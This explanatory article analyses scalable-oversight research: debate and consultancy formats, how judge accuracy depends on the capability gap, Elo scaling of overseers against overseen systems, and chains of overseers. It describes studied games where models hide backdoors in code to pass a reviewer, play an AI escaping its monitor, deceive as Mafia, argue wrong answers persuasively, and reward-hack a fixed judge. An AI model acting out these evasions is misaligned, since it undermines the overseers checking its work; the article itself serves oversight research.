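# How the success of AI oversight changes with the capability gap between judge and debaters

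## Judges, debaters and how the gap between them is measured

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that are better at a task than whoever checks their work. One proposed method is debate, in which two strong AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge, either a person or a smaller model, reads the arguments and picks a winner. Researchers have studied debate since 2018, with people and with language models in each role. The arguments have made some judges much more accurate, but have not helped others or have made them less accurate. One possible reason is the capability gap, meaning how much stronger the debaters are than the judge. If the judge's accuracy depends on this gap, oversight gets harder with each new generation of models unless judges improve as fast, but if it depends on the judge's own ability, a good enough judge could remain effective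 for a long time.

### Why anyone would let a weaker judge decide

Much of today's AI training depends on judgements of a model's outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate the outputs, and training pushes the model toward those that earn high ratings. If the raters can't tell a correct proof from a plausible one, training will favour plausible proofs whether or not they are correct. A more capable judge would help, but none is available for frontier systems. People can't fill that role for a system that outperforms all of them, and an equally capable AI judge would itself need a check. Developers are left with judges they trust more but that are less capable, usually people or an older, smaller model.

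Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, argued that a judge weaker than the debaters might be enough. In their example, a novice at the board game Go cannot assess a move by AlphaZero, a program far stronger than any human player. But a second copy of AlphaZero can show the best countermove, and the two copies can play on to the end of the game, where the novice only has to count the score. Debate is meant to work the same way, with each side exposing flaws in the other's arguments until the remaining disagreement is small enough for the judge to settle.

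"AI safety via debate" draws an analogy from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. It replaces the human judge with a fast algorithm, one whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the question. Working alone, this judge can settle problems in the class P. If one strong system gives it a solution to check, it can settle problems in NP. If two strong systems debate for polynomially many turns and both play perfectly, it can settle problems in PSPACE, which includes perfect play in turn-limited Go. The debaters in this theorem have unlimited computing power and the judge has very little, so in theory the gap does no harm.

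The theorem assumes a judge who never errs on the last small claim, but real judges sometimes do. With real judges, the scheme depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They treat whether this holds in a given setting as an empirical question. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) listed another open question, whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are also better than they are at persuasion and deception.

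### How a debate and a consultancy run

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on vacation. One debater, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans toward Bob. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange stops when one debater has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge follows this single line of argument instead of comparing every destination. The game is zero-sum (one debater's win is the other's loss), so each debater has a reason to find the strongest reply. If both do so at every turn, the end of that one line is evidence about all the lines they left out.

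Most experiments use a stricter format. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) start with a question that has two possible answers, one of them right. They assign one answer to each debater, using the same model for both, and run three rounds with a limit of 150 words a turn. In the default version, both debaters write at the same time, so each sees only the earlier rounds. The debaters may reason in private before writing, but the judge reads only their arguments. The judge then chooses an answer, which the experimenters compare with the answer key.

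In consultancy, only one model argues, and it argues for a single answer. The judge may question it before deciding. A consultant arguing for Bali would describe the beaches and mention the passport only if the judge thought to ask. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in this position, which makes consultancy a natural comparison for debate.

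In the usual version of consultancy, the experimenters order the consultant to defend the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues intend this as a worst case of RLHF, and they concede that it probably makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat. In open consultancy, the model argues for the answer it favours. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compares open consultancy with a different form of debate, in which one model proposes a solution, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and the judge rules it correct or incorrect. The judge therefore assesses one solution instead of choosing between two answers, which affects how to score the verdicts.

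### Three ways to make a gap

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, acknowledge that no current experiment fully reproduces the case people worry about, in which a judge faces systems more capable than it in most respects. Experimenters approximate this case instead, some by recruiting human judges who lack expertise in the topic. Three methods are common with AI judges.

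One way to create an information gap is to hide a text from the judge. The debaters read a story several thousand words long, while the judge sees only the question, the arguments and whatever passages the debaters quote, with each quotation marked by a program as genuine or not. This gap is easy to control, and the same judge's performance with the full text provides a natural upper bound. Kenton and colleagues note that extra rounds of debate had not helped in earlier work on such stories, which suggests that rebuttal added little. They also note that judges had done better with genuine quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. Future overseers may also lack a trusted program to certify evidence.

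Another method is to use a smaller model as judge and let both sides see the same material. The gap then covers knowledge, reasoning and persuasion together, as it presumably would with future systems, but its size is harder to measure. Elasky and colleagues report how often each model solves the tasks alone. In one of their pairings, on competitive programming, the debater solves 73.7% and the judge 65.2%. In another, on abstract grid puzzles, the figures are 62.5% and 12.5%. Both pairings have a weaker judge and stronger debaters, but the gap is 8.5 percentage points in the first and 50 in the second.

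A smaller model does not always start out weaker at the task. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a larger model against a smaller, fixed judge on mathematics problems. The judge could solve about 67% of the held-out problems itself. The larger model started slightly below that level and gained its advantage over the judge only during training.

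The remaining method limits the judge's reasoning. In one experiment, the same researchers switched off the judge's chain of thought (the working that a model writes out before it answers) and kept its reply under fifty words, so that it retained its knowledge but could hardly solve the problems by itself. However, limiting reasoning does not reliably weaken a judge. In the 2024 study, letting judges reason step by step tended to lower their accuracy or make no clear difference, and the researchers guessed that weaker judges trusted their own working over the debaters' better arguments. *SLMJury* (2026), a comparison of 16 small judge models on 10 benchmarks, found that whether longer reasoning hurts depends on the structure of the task.

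These methods create gaps that close in different ways. A judge who lacks the text can do as well as anybody once they have one genuine quotation. A judge who lacks the skill may see the decisive step and still not follow it. When Kenton and colleagues (2024) read a sample of failed debates, they found that the correct debater had often identified the flaw but the judge had not used it. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, call information asymmetry "a poor proxy for capability asymmetry". That seems right for studying how oversight changes with the capability gap, because making a judge as capable as the debaters doesn't give it the text they have read. Hidden-text experiments are still informative about the common situation in which an AI system has read far more than the person checking it.

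### Scoring the judge

Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the verdict matches the answer key. It can't show by itself whether the arguments helped, since a strong judge may have known the answers already. Gain over the unaided judge is judge accuracy minus the accuracy of the same judge answering without arguments. Kenton and colleagues measured unaided accuracy in separate runs. Carro and colleagues asked each judge for an answer before and after the debate, which also lets them count how often a debate led a judge to abandon a correct answer.

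Gain over consultancy is the judge's accuracy after a debate minus its accuracy after a consultancy. This gain and the gain over the judge's unaided accuracy can have opposite signs. If a judge scores 70% unaided, 60% after a consultancy and 66% after a debate, its accuracy after the debate is 6 percentage points higher than after the consultancy but 4 points lower than its unaided accuracy.

Accuracy has a further weakness when the judge accepts or rejects a single proposed answer. Strong models are mostly right, so a judge who approves everything will be mostly right too. In the 2024 study, consultants who were free to choose which answer to argue for picked the correct one on 84% of the questions where nobody had a hidden text, so a judge who approved every answer would have scored 84%. The invented verdicts below, on 100 proposed answers of which 80 are correct, show how accuracy can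 mislead.

| | Judge who always agrees | Judge who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted (of 80) | 80 | 60 |
| Wrong answers rejected (of 20) | 0 | 16 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 76% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Matthews correlation | 0 | 0.46 |

The agreeable judge, which calls every answer correct, is useless but ranks first on accuracy. It does not rank first on macro-F1, which is the plain average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts, so the rarer verdict counts as much as the common one. Each F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of those verdicts that were right) and recall (the share of answers deserving that verdict that received it). The agreeable judge scores 0.89 for "correct", zero for "incorrect", and 0.44 overall. Elasky and colleagues chose macro-F1 for this reason.

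The Matthews correlation uses all four counts at once. Let TP be the correct answers accepted, TN the wrong answers rejected, FP the wrong answers accepted and FN the correct answers rejected. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

It runs from −1 to 1, and zero means the verdicts carry no information about correctness. If a judge never rejects anything, the formula gives 0/0, which by convention counts as zero. Kenton and colleagues track this number throughout their 2026 training runs, and they treat a fall in it as a sign that the model has begun winning approval through the judge's errors.

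One more measure scores the trained model where the others score the judge. The share of the performance gap recovered comes from Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, who trained strong models on labels from weak ones. In the form given by *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), it is

(weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

where "weak" is the weak supervisor's own performance, "weak-to-strong" is that of the strong model trained on the weak labels, and "strong ceiling" is that of the strong model trained on true answers. A value of 0 means that the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and 1 that the weak labels cost nothing. The floor can change from study to study. When Kenton and colleagues report that debate recovers about 45% of the gap, the floor is a model trained against the same judge without a critic (72.6% accuracy),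 the ceiling is training on the answer key (77.3%), and debate reaches 74.7%. That 45% is about two percentage points.

### Absolute, relative and threshold dependence

Let J and D be the strengths of the judge and the debaters on the same scale, and let S(J, D) be the judge's success on whichever measure is in use. The central question is how S varies with J and D.

Under absolute dependence, S(J, D) = f(J), so success depends only on the judge's own level. Under relative dependence, S(J, D) = g(D − J), so only the gap matters, and raising both sides equally changes nothing. Under threshold dependence, the arguments don't help until the judge reaches some minimum level. A pure threshold is a special case of absolute dependence, but it deserves its own name because improving a judge has no effect below the minimum and perhaps little effect above it. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*,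 Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) include such a minimum in their model of oversight skill, along with an upper level past which more general ability no longer increases that skill.

The table gives invented success rates, in percent, for three judges and two strengths of debater.

| Judge level | Debater level | Gap | Absolute | Relative | Threshold at level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 60 | 60 | 50 |
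| 3 | 5 | 2 | 70 | 70 | 75 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 80 | 80 | 75 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 70 | 60 | 75 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 80 | 70 | 75 |

The same numbers can form a grid, with a row for each judge and a column for each debater. If success depends only on the judge's absolute capability, the values are constant across each row. If it depends on the capability gap, the values are equal along the diagonals, where judge and debater capability rise together. A threshold divides the grid into a block of low values and a block of high values. These patterns can also combine, for example if the gap matters only above a threshold.

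In the top half of the table, where the debaters are fixed at level 5, the absolute and relative columns are identical because any function of D − J is a function of J alone when D is constant. An experimenter could test fifty judges against one debater, get a clean rising curve, and still not know which rule produced it. This design is common. Carro and colleagues hold the debater constant throughout. Kenton and colleagues (2024) did the same in their main experiments and varied the debaters separately, with two judges.

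Changing only the debaters is more informative but still leaves several explanations possible. If success changes with D, strict absolute dependence is false, but success might depend on the debaters alone, in which case a better judge would not help. If success stays flat, the result is equally consistent with absolute dependence and with a judge stuck below a threshold. Relative dependence also doesn't determine the direction of any change. A larger gap could help the judge, because stronger debaters include both a more persuasive liar and an opponent better able to expose the lie.

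Testing whether success depends on the relative gap or on absolute capability requires varying both the judge and the debaters, with at least two levels of each. The most useful comparison raises both by the same amount. For example, moving from judge 2 against debater 5 to judge 3 against debater 6 keeps the gap at 3. Success would stay at 60% if it depended on the relative gap, but would rise from 60% to 70% if it depended on absolute capability. Finding a threshold requires more than two levels of judge.

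Even a full grid needs careful interpretation, because the conclusion can depend on the capability scale and the outcome measured. A finding of absolute dependence holds under any relabelling of the scale that keeps the order, but a finding of relative dependence requires equal steps to mean the same thing everywhere on the scale. Equal steps in solve rate may not meet this requirement (the step from 10% to 20% may be nothing like the step from 80% to 90%), and chess-style Elo ratings meet it only by assuming that the odds of winning depend on the difference in rating. Better judges know more, so accuracy will tend to rise with J whatever the debaters do, while the gain over the unaided judge may shrink because there is less room to improve. Engels and colleagues collected such a grid by playing every model as overseer against every model as the system under oversight.

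## Elo scaling of overseers and the systems they oversee

Engels and colleagues filled four of these grids, one for each of four games in which one model tries to defeat oversight and another tries to prevent it. Each cell holds the share of games that one overseer (the "Guard") won against one overseen system (the "Houdini"). From each grid, the researchers fitted two lines showing how skill in each role changes with a model's general ability. The slopes show how much each side gains from becoming more capable, so comparing them can indicate whether the success of oversight depends on the capability gap or on the overseer's own level.

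The researchers list 14 models, all from before May 2025. They measured each model's general ability by its score on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The scores run from 1103 for Llama 3.2 3B to 1377 for a version of ChatGPT-4o. Each model served as both an overseer and an overseen system. The Debate grid omits Gemini Pro, and the Wargames grid omits Claude 3.5 Haiku, which refused to play, so both grids are 13 by 13.

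### From win rates to ratings

Chess organisations use Elo ratings to predict a result from the difference between two players' ratings. The same formula works for an overseer with rating EG and an overseen system with rating EH. The probability that the overseer wins is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((EH − EG)/400))

An overseer with the same rating as the system it oversees has a 50% chance of winning. A 400-point lead multiplies its odds by ten, raising the chance to 91%, and a 400-point deficit lowers it to 9%. The base of 10 and the divisor of 400 in the Elo formula are conventions from chess.

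Every model gets two of these domain ratings in each game, one as overseer and one as overseen system, because a model might be good at catching deception and bad at practising it. The researchers fitted the ratings numerically to the observed win rates. Only differences between ratings affect the predictions, so adding 100 points to every rating in a game doesn't change them. A rating of 1300 in Mafia therefore can't be compared with one of 1300 in Debate.

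In a full grid, 28 ratings stand in for 196 win rates. This relies on an assumption that matters for debate, which is that a better overseer's odds of winning exceed a worse one's by the same factor against every opponent. Suppose overseer A wins 60% of games against system X and 40% against a stronger system Y, while overseer B wins 80% against X. The Elo formula then implies that B wins 64% against Y. The true figure might be 85% if a good judge can use the better arguments that Y produces and a poor judge only gets confused by them. The fitted ratings would average out this pattern, but someone could still look for it in the raw win rates.

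### The plateau model

The next step is to relate domain Elo to general Elo. Engels and colleagues expected this relation to have a flat part, a rising part and another flat part. Below some minimum level, a model can't play the game at all, so small improvements in general ability make no difference (their example is a toddler playing chess). Above that level, more general ability brings more skill. At some higher level the model plays as well as the game allows, as two perfect players of tic-tac-toe do, and further ability is wasted. Writing g for general Elo, the model is

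E(g) = E1 when g ≤ g1
E(g) = E1 + α(g − g1) when g1 < g < g2
E(g) = E2 when g ≥ g2

Here g1 and g2 are the general ratings at which the rise begins and ends, and E1 and E2 are the domain ratings on the two plateaus. The slope α, (E2 − E1)/(g2 − g1), is the increase in domain Elo per point of general Elo. If α is 2, a model with 100 more points on Chatbot Arena has 200 more in the game. The researchers acknowledge that the straight line is a simplification and that the true relation may be curved in the middle.

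They checked this shape on Counting-to-21, a simple game in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by starting with 1 and then bringing the count to 6, 11, 16 and 21. The researchers asked each model to write a program that chooses the next move based on the moves so far, and then played the programs against each other.

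The ratings showed both plateaus with a rise between them. The upper plateau began once models found the optimal strategy, and among the strongest models the first player had consistently higher ratings than the second, as the game's solution predicts. Some of the weaker models did not fit the curve. Engels and colleagues suspect the leaderboard is the cause, since people may vote for answers they like and not only for answers that require ability.

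Counting-to-21 was a favourable test, though. Its perfect strategy fits in a few lines of code, so skill has an obvious ceiling that ordinary models can reach. Nobody knows whether persuading a judge has a ceiling, or how capable a model would need to be to reach it. The test supports the three-part curve as a possible shape, but it doesn't show where the plateaus lie in a game like Debate.

For the oversight games, the researchers didn't require all three parts. They chose between a straight line and a line with a plateau using the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalizes each extra parameter. This is a sensible precaution with at most 14 points on each line, but it also means that a straight fit is weak evidence against a plateau, since the strongest models may not have been strong enough to reach one.

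The leaderboard scores are also a possible source of error. Critics have claimed that a company can raise a model's score by more than 100 points, over a third of the range in these experiments, by testing many versions privately before release. Arena, the company that runs the leaderboard, replied that this number came from a simulation with arbitrary settings. It estimated the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes come in. Arena is defending its own product, but if its estimate is roughly right, the effect on the fitted lines is negligible. An error of 100 points in two or three of the models could noticeably change a slope.

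### What the slopes imply

The paper's equations have a consequence for the central question about absolute and relative dependence. What follows is a deduction from them. Let g be the overseer's general Elo and h the overseen system's. On the straight parts of the two curves,

EG = aG + mG·g
EH = aH + mH·h

where mG and mH are the slopes and aG and aH are constants. The chance of success depends only on EH − EG, which is

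EH − EG = (aH − aG) + mH·h − mG·g

Adding and subtracting mH·g turns this into

EH − EG = constant + mH(h − g) + (mH − mG)g

The first bracket is the capability gap. The last term depends on the overseer's level alone and vanishes only when the slopes mG and mH are equal. In that case success depends only on the gap, which is purely relative dependence. If mH is zero, h drops out and success depends only on the overseer, which is absolute dependence. In all other cases, both the gap and the overall level matter.

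The table gives worked examples with invented slopes. In every row, the overseer starts with a 50% chance of success. The columns give its chance if only the overseen system gains 100 points of general Elo, and if both sides do.

| Overseer's slope (mG) | Overseen system's slope (mH) | Only the overseen system gains 100 | Both gain 100 | Points the overseer needs to get back to 50% after the overseen system gains 100 |
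|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 36% | 50% | 100 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 43% | 57% | 50 |
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 64% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 36% | 43% | 200 |
| 0 | 1 | 36% | 36% | no number is enough |

The last column, 100 × mH/mG, is probably the most practical way to think about the slopes. It gives the number of Elo points overseers must gain for every 100 gained by the systems they oversee to keep their success rate constant. At a ratio of 1, overseers must improve as fast as those systems. At a ratio of one half, they can fall steadily further behind without a drop in their success rate, while at a ratio of 2, their success rate falls even if both improve equally.

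Because of the plateaus, these conclusions only hold for a particular range of abilities. An overseer below its minimum level has a slope of zero, so improving it slightly has no effect (threshold dependence). A flat line for the overseen system has two possible explanations in the plateau model. The system may have reached the upper plateau, where even much stronger systems would do no better. Or it may still be on the lower plateau, where none of the models can do the task but a sufficiently strong one would start to win more often. These two cases look identical in the data if every model tested is on the same plateau.

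The capability gap alone determines the probability of success only in games with equal slopes. In any other game, two pairings with the same gap can have different success rates. Descriptions of this research sometimes leave this out. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), a paper on limiting what AI agents may do without approval, describes it as a study of the probability of success "as a function of the capability gap".

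### Four games

In the party game Mafia, five villagers act as the overseers and try to find the one player who is secretly the Mafia. Each night the Mafia eliminates a player, and each day all the players talk and then vote to eliminate a suspect. The villagers win if they vote out the Mafia, which wins if it survives until the two sides are equal in number. Both sides' performance rises roughly linearly with general Elo, but the villagers' rises faster. More general ability therefore improves detection more than deception, at least with this number of players and with all the villagers equally capable. In terms of the table above, the overseer needs to gain fewer than 100 points to offset a 100-point gain by the Mafia.

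In Backdoor Code, the overseen system tries to hide a fault in a working program, and the overseer reviews the result. The programs come from 225 competition-level coding problems. The overseen system wins only if the altered program still passes its original tests, fails on some other input, and gets past the reviewer. Both lines rise, but the overseen system's is steeper than the reviewer's, which is shallow and, in one version of the analysis, nearly flat. This is the worst trend for oversight among the four games. Reviewers start well ahead, since even the strongest overseen systems won only about half of their games against the weakest reviewers. But with these slopes the lead shrinks as both sides improve, and Engels and colleagues point out that a future model could be better at attacking than at reviewing, unless skill saturates first.

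The slope of the steeper line mostly reflects coding competence. Stronger models won more often because more of their altered programs worked, but their working programs were no more likely than those of weaker models to get past the reviewer that the researchers used for this check. If v is the share of problems on which a system produces a working entry and c is the share of those entries that the reviewer catches, the system's success rate is v(1 − c). In these experiments, v rose with general ability and c hardly changed. Because v can't exceed 100%, the line should flatten once models produce a working entry every time, unless they also get better at deceiving the reviewer.

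Wargames is a text role-play about a fictional AI company. One model plays an AI trying to escape and another plays the system monitoring it. In each of five rounds, both submit five actions. A third model, always Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrates what happens and decides at the end whether the AI escaped. The researchers ran 50 games for each pair of models. The monitor's line rises and the escaping AI's line is mostly flat, although an online summary by Engels and colleagues describes the latter as rising slowly, with a noisier fit.

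This is weak evidence about real escapes because, as the researchers say, writing a plan in a role-play is very different from carrying it out. The narrator also decides every game, and if it can't tell a brilliant plan from an adequate one, stronger players will gain nothing from their better plans. The researchers tried to make the escaping AI's line rise by making the setting more realistic, with stricter narration and fewer actions, but this made little difference.

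In Debate, the judge is the overseer and the debaters are the overseen system. The format follows the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, with one model arguing both sides. The judge wins by choosing the correct answer. The researchers used 20 questions from each of four datasets: TruthfulQA (questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions), QuALITY (questions about long stories), PrOntoQA (short logical deductions), and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions). On the first three datasets, the judges' line rises and the debaters' line is flat. On BoolQ, both lines are mostly flat.

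| Game | Overseer's line | Overseen system's line | Who benefits if both improve equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | rises, steeper | rises | overseer |
| Debate (TruthfulQA, QuALITY, PrOntoQA) | rises | flat | judge |
| Debate (BoolQ) | mostly flat | mostly flat | neither, or hardly |
| Backdoor Code | rises slightly | rises, steeper | overseen system |
| Wargames | rises | mostly flat | overseer |

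No game has two rising lines with the same slope, so none shows pure relative dependence. Debate on three datasets comes closest to absolute dependence, followed closely by Wargames. Engels and colleagues conclude that designers should look for games where the overseer starts ahead and has the steeper line. They consider Debate promising because a specialised judge might remain effective against extremely persuasive debaters. They also use the fitted lines to estimate how well a chain of overseers would perform.

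### Why the debaters' line might be flat

The hopeful conclusion about Debate depends on the line staying flat beyond the models tested. There are several possible reasons why the line is flat, and they affect whether it would stay that way.

Engels and colleagues expected the judge's accuracy to stay the same because of the structure of the game. Using a stronger model on both sides improves both the liar and the honest debater, and these improvements may cancel out. That would tell us about evenly matched opponents, but it wouldn't show that judges can resist persuasion. Without an equally strong opponent, a strong model might be much better than a weak one at arguing for a wrong answer. We couldn't detect this from the debaters' rating, because it describes a pair of models that always improve together.

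The balance could also fail if the two debaters cooperated to deceive the judge, or if one answer were easier to argue for regardless of whether it was true. The researchers mention both problems but don't cover them in their experiments.

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir et al., 2025) proposes a measure that could separate the two effects. This "agent score difference" measures how much an oversight method favours truth-telling over deception. Measuring it with debaters of increasing strength could show whether honesty keeps its advantage as both sides become more persuasive. The shared Elo rating can only show that the judge's overall accuracy hasn't changed much.

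On TruthfulQA nothing is hidden from the judge, so a judge can ignore the debate and give its own answer. If every judge did this, the results would show the same pattern, with a rising line for judges and a flat one for debaters. The grid has no column for unaided judges, so the ratings can't show whether the debates helped on these questions.

QuALITY is better evidence on this point. The judge can't see the story, so it should do only slightly better than chance if it ignores the debate. A rising line for judges on QuALITY suggests that better judges get more out of the arguments. But hiding the story also gives every debater the same information advantage over the judge, whatever the debater's general Elo. If a weak model can find the right quotation as well as a strong one, the flat line for debaters reflects their access to the text, and it may not carry over to questions where the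 reasoning is the hard part.

The line may also be flat because all 14 models are on the lower plateau, too weak at persuasion for differences among them to matter. In that case, it could start to rise with stronger debaters. Engels and colleagues probably made this more likely by prompting the models to be adversarial instead of training them to win. They did so partly because they couldn't fine-tune many of the proprietary models, and they acknowledge that prompting may understate what a truly adversarial model could do.

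The plateau model's slope can be positive or zero, but not negative. In Debate, a negative slope would mean that stronger debaters make the judge more accurate, and Engels and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which this happened. Some of their own fitted slopes were slightly negative. They treated these as artifacts of fitting a flat line and set them to zero in later calculations. That seems reasonable given the noise in the data, but it means the analysis isn't well suited to finding the effect that advocates of debate most want to see.

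### How far the data reach

The models span a narrow range of ability. The strongest is 274 points above the weakest on Chatbot Arena, so no debater in the experiments was further than that ahead of its judge. By the Elo formula, people would prefer the strongest model's answer to the weakest's about 83% of the time.

In most of the grid, the judge is also at least as strong as the debaters. Debate has 169 pairings. The judge and the debaters are the same model in 13, and the judge is stronger in 78. Of the remaining 78, only 6 put the debaters more than 200 points ahead. The fitted lines combine all the pairings, which uses the data efficiently if the Elo formula is right. But if weak judges fail in some special way against much stronger debaters, those 6 pairings would have little influence on the result.

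Small samples add to the uncertainty. If the true success rate is 70%, the standard error for a single pairing is about 10 percentage points with the 20 questions in Debate, 6.5 with the 50 games in Wargames, and about 3 with the 225 problems in Backdoor Code. Domain ratings are less noisy because each one pools a whole row or column of pairings. If each pairing in Debate gives one independent verdict per question, a debater's rating rests on 260 verdicts and has a standard error of roughly 24 Elo points. When a line is fitted through 13 such ratings against the models' general Elo scores, its slope has a standard error of about 0.09.

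So the true slope of the debaters' line on one dataset could easily be 0.17, about two standard errors above zero, and still look flat. A slope that small makes little difference within the range tested. But if debaters gained another 400 Elo points and the judge didn't improve, a judge who had been right 75% of the time would be right only 67% of the time. The agreement between three datasets makes a large positive slope less likely but doesn't rule out a small one, which would matter when the debaters are far ahead.

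The opposite problem, a slope that looks too small, probably affects the weaker judges. A judge that guesses at random between two answers is right 50% of the time, however strong the debaters are. Under the Elo formula, though, a judge's predicted success falls toward zero as the gap grows, and a judge 241 domain points below the debaters should be right only 20% of the time. A judge would do that badly only if the debate misled it. Debates do make some judges less accurate, but a judge that merely fails to follow the arguments will stay near 50%.

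One way to include guessing would be to change the formula to

p = 1/2 + 1/2 × 1 / (1 + 10^((EH − EG)/400))

so that p runs from 50% to 100%. This makes a considerable difference to the ratings of weak judges. Going from 55% to 60% accuracy is worth about 35 points under the ordinary formula and 141 under the amended one. Going from 90% to 95% is worth 130 and 141. The ordinary formula therefore squeezes weak judges together, and it could create the appearance of a lower plateau where judges are in fact improving steadily. It would also make predictions for weak judges too pessimistic, in cases where the judge can fall back on guessing.

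Mafia has a floor on the villagers' win rate. If each day's vote eliminated a player at random, the villagers would win 37.5% of games that open with a vote and about 47% of games that open at night. An extrapolation far below these rates would be correct only if the Mafia were steering the vote as well as avoiding detection. Backdoor Code and Wargames have no obvious equivalent, since a reviewer that approves every program loses to every working backdoor.

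## Chains of overseers, each somewhat stronger than the last

A judge that is too weak to check a far stronger system might still be able to check one that is only slightly stronger. Each trusted system would help align a somewhat stronger one, which would then become the next overseer, until the chain reaches the target system. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight, and other researchers call it bootstrapping. Oversight is easier across several small capability gaps than across one large one, but every added link is another chance for it to fail.

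### Multiplying the links

Engels and colleagues treat each link as one of their single-step games and count the chain as a success only if the overseer wins every game. If the links succeed with probabilities p1, p2, …, pn, the chain succeeds with probability p1 × p2 × … × pn. For example, a chain of three links that each succeed 90% of the time succeeds 73% of the time.

The effect of splitting a gap is easiest to see when both slopes equal 1, so that 100 points of general Elo bring 100 points of domain Elo in either role. Let Δg be the general gap, meaning the target's general Elo minus the first overseer's. Let Δd be the domain gap, meaning the target's rating as an overseen system minus the first overseer's rating as an overseer. An overseer facing a system of its own general level then has a domain lead of

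A = Δg − Δd

With equal slopes, this same-level lead is a fixed property of the game, whatever the level of the two sides. If the chain has n equal steps, each system is Δg/n points above its overseer, so the overseer's lead falls to A − Δg/n. Putting that into the Elo formula and multiplying the links gives

P(n) = [1 + 10^(−(A − Δg/n)/400)]^(−n)

A larger n improves the odds inside the brackets but also raises them to a higher power. The table works through two examples.

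| General gap | Domain gap | Steps | Overseer's lead at each step | Success at each step | Success of the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 300 | 1 | −300 | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| 500 | 300 | 2 | −50 | 42.9% | 18.4% |
| 500 | 300 | 3 | 33 | 54.8% | 16.4% |
| 800 | 200 | 1 | −200 | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| 800 | 200 | 2 | 200 | 76.0% | 57.7% |
| 800 | 200 | 3 | 333 | 87.2% | 66.3% |
| 800 | 200 | 4 | 400 | 90.9% | 68.3% |
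| 800 | 200 | 5 | 440 | 92.6% | 68.2% |

Chaining hardly helps with the 500-point gap but nearly triples the success rate with the 800-point gap, because the same-level lead is 200 points in the first example and 600 in the second. A lead of 200 gives the overseer a 76% chance of success against an equally capable system, and no link can do better than that, however small the steps become. Three links at that ceiling would give only 44%. With a lead of 600 the ceiling is 97%, so the chain can use more links without lowering its maximum success rate as much.

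This also explains why oversight gets easier if the general gap grows while the domain gap stays the same, a result that Engels and colleagues call counterintuitive. Raising Δg while holding Δd fixed increases A, so the comparison is between two different games, and the overseer has a larger advantage in the one with the larger Δg. Within a single game, a more capable target raises both gaps (unless its line is flat), and the chain's chance of success falls.

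### How many steps to take

Engels and colleagues searched numerically for the best number of steps, trying every number from 1 to 20, and then proved results for some limiting cases in which both slopes equal 1. As the domain gap grows without limit, the best number of steps goes to one. One step is also best when the domain gap equals the general gap, because A is then zero, so the overseer has at most an even chance at any link and extra links lower the overall chance of success. With both gaps at 500, for example, one step succeeds 5.3% of the time and two steps 3.7%. The numerical search suggests that one step remains best whenever the domain gap is larger than the general gap. For other slopes, the boundary appears to be where the domain gap equals the general gap times the average of the two slopes.

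At the other extreme, where the game strongly favours the overseer, the best number of steps approaches

n* = Δg × ln(10)/400

or about one step for every 174 points of general Elo. There is a short way to see why. When failures are rare, the chain's total chance of failure is roughly n times the chance at one link. The chance at one link is proportional to 10^(Δg/(400n)), which can also be written as e^(c/n) with c = Δg × ln(10)/400. The product n × e^(c/n) is smallest when n = c.

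For a gap of 1,500 points, the formula gives 8.6 links, and the numerical search found 9. For the 800-point example it gives 4.6, close to the best value of 4. For the 500-point example it gives 2.9, but the best number is 2. The overseer's lead in that example is too small for the approximation to work well, so the formula is a poor guide in difficult games, where it gives too many links.

### What a better first judge is worth

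Suppose the first judge in the 800-point example improves by 100 points of general Elo. Because the slope is 1, both gaps shrink by 100, to 700 and 100. The table compares this with raising every overseer's domain Elo by 100 points at the same general ability, perhaps through better training for the task or a better set of rules.

| | One step | Best chain |
|---|---|---|
| Original (gaps of 800 and 200) | 24.0% | 68.3% (4 steps) |
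| First judge 100 points better (700 and 100) | 36.0% | 71.7% (4 steps) |
| Every overseer 100 domain points better (800 and 100) | 36.0% | 80.4% (5 steps) |

If the first judge oversees the target directly, each improvement adds 12 percentage points. In a chain, improving the first judge adds only 3.4 points, while improving every overseer still adds 12. A better first judge narrows the capability gap the chain has to cover, but it doesn't change the same-level lead, which limits every link.

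The benefit is slightly smaller if developers can't choose new intermediate systems to suit the better judge. Then only the first link improves, from 90.9% to 94.7%, and the whole chain's success rate reaches 71.1%. Even if the first link never failed, the chain would reach only 75.1%, because the other three links would not improve.

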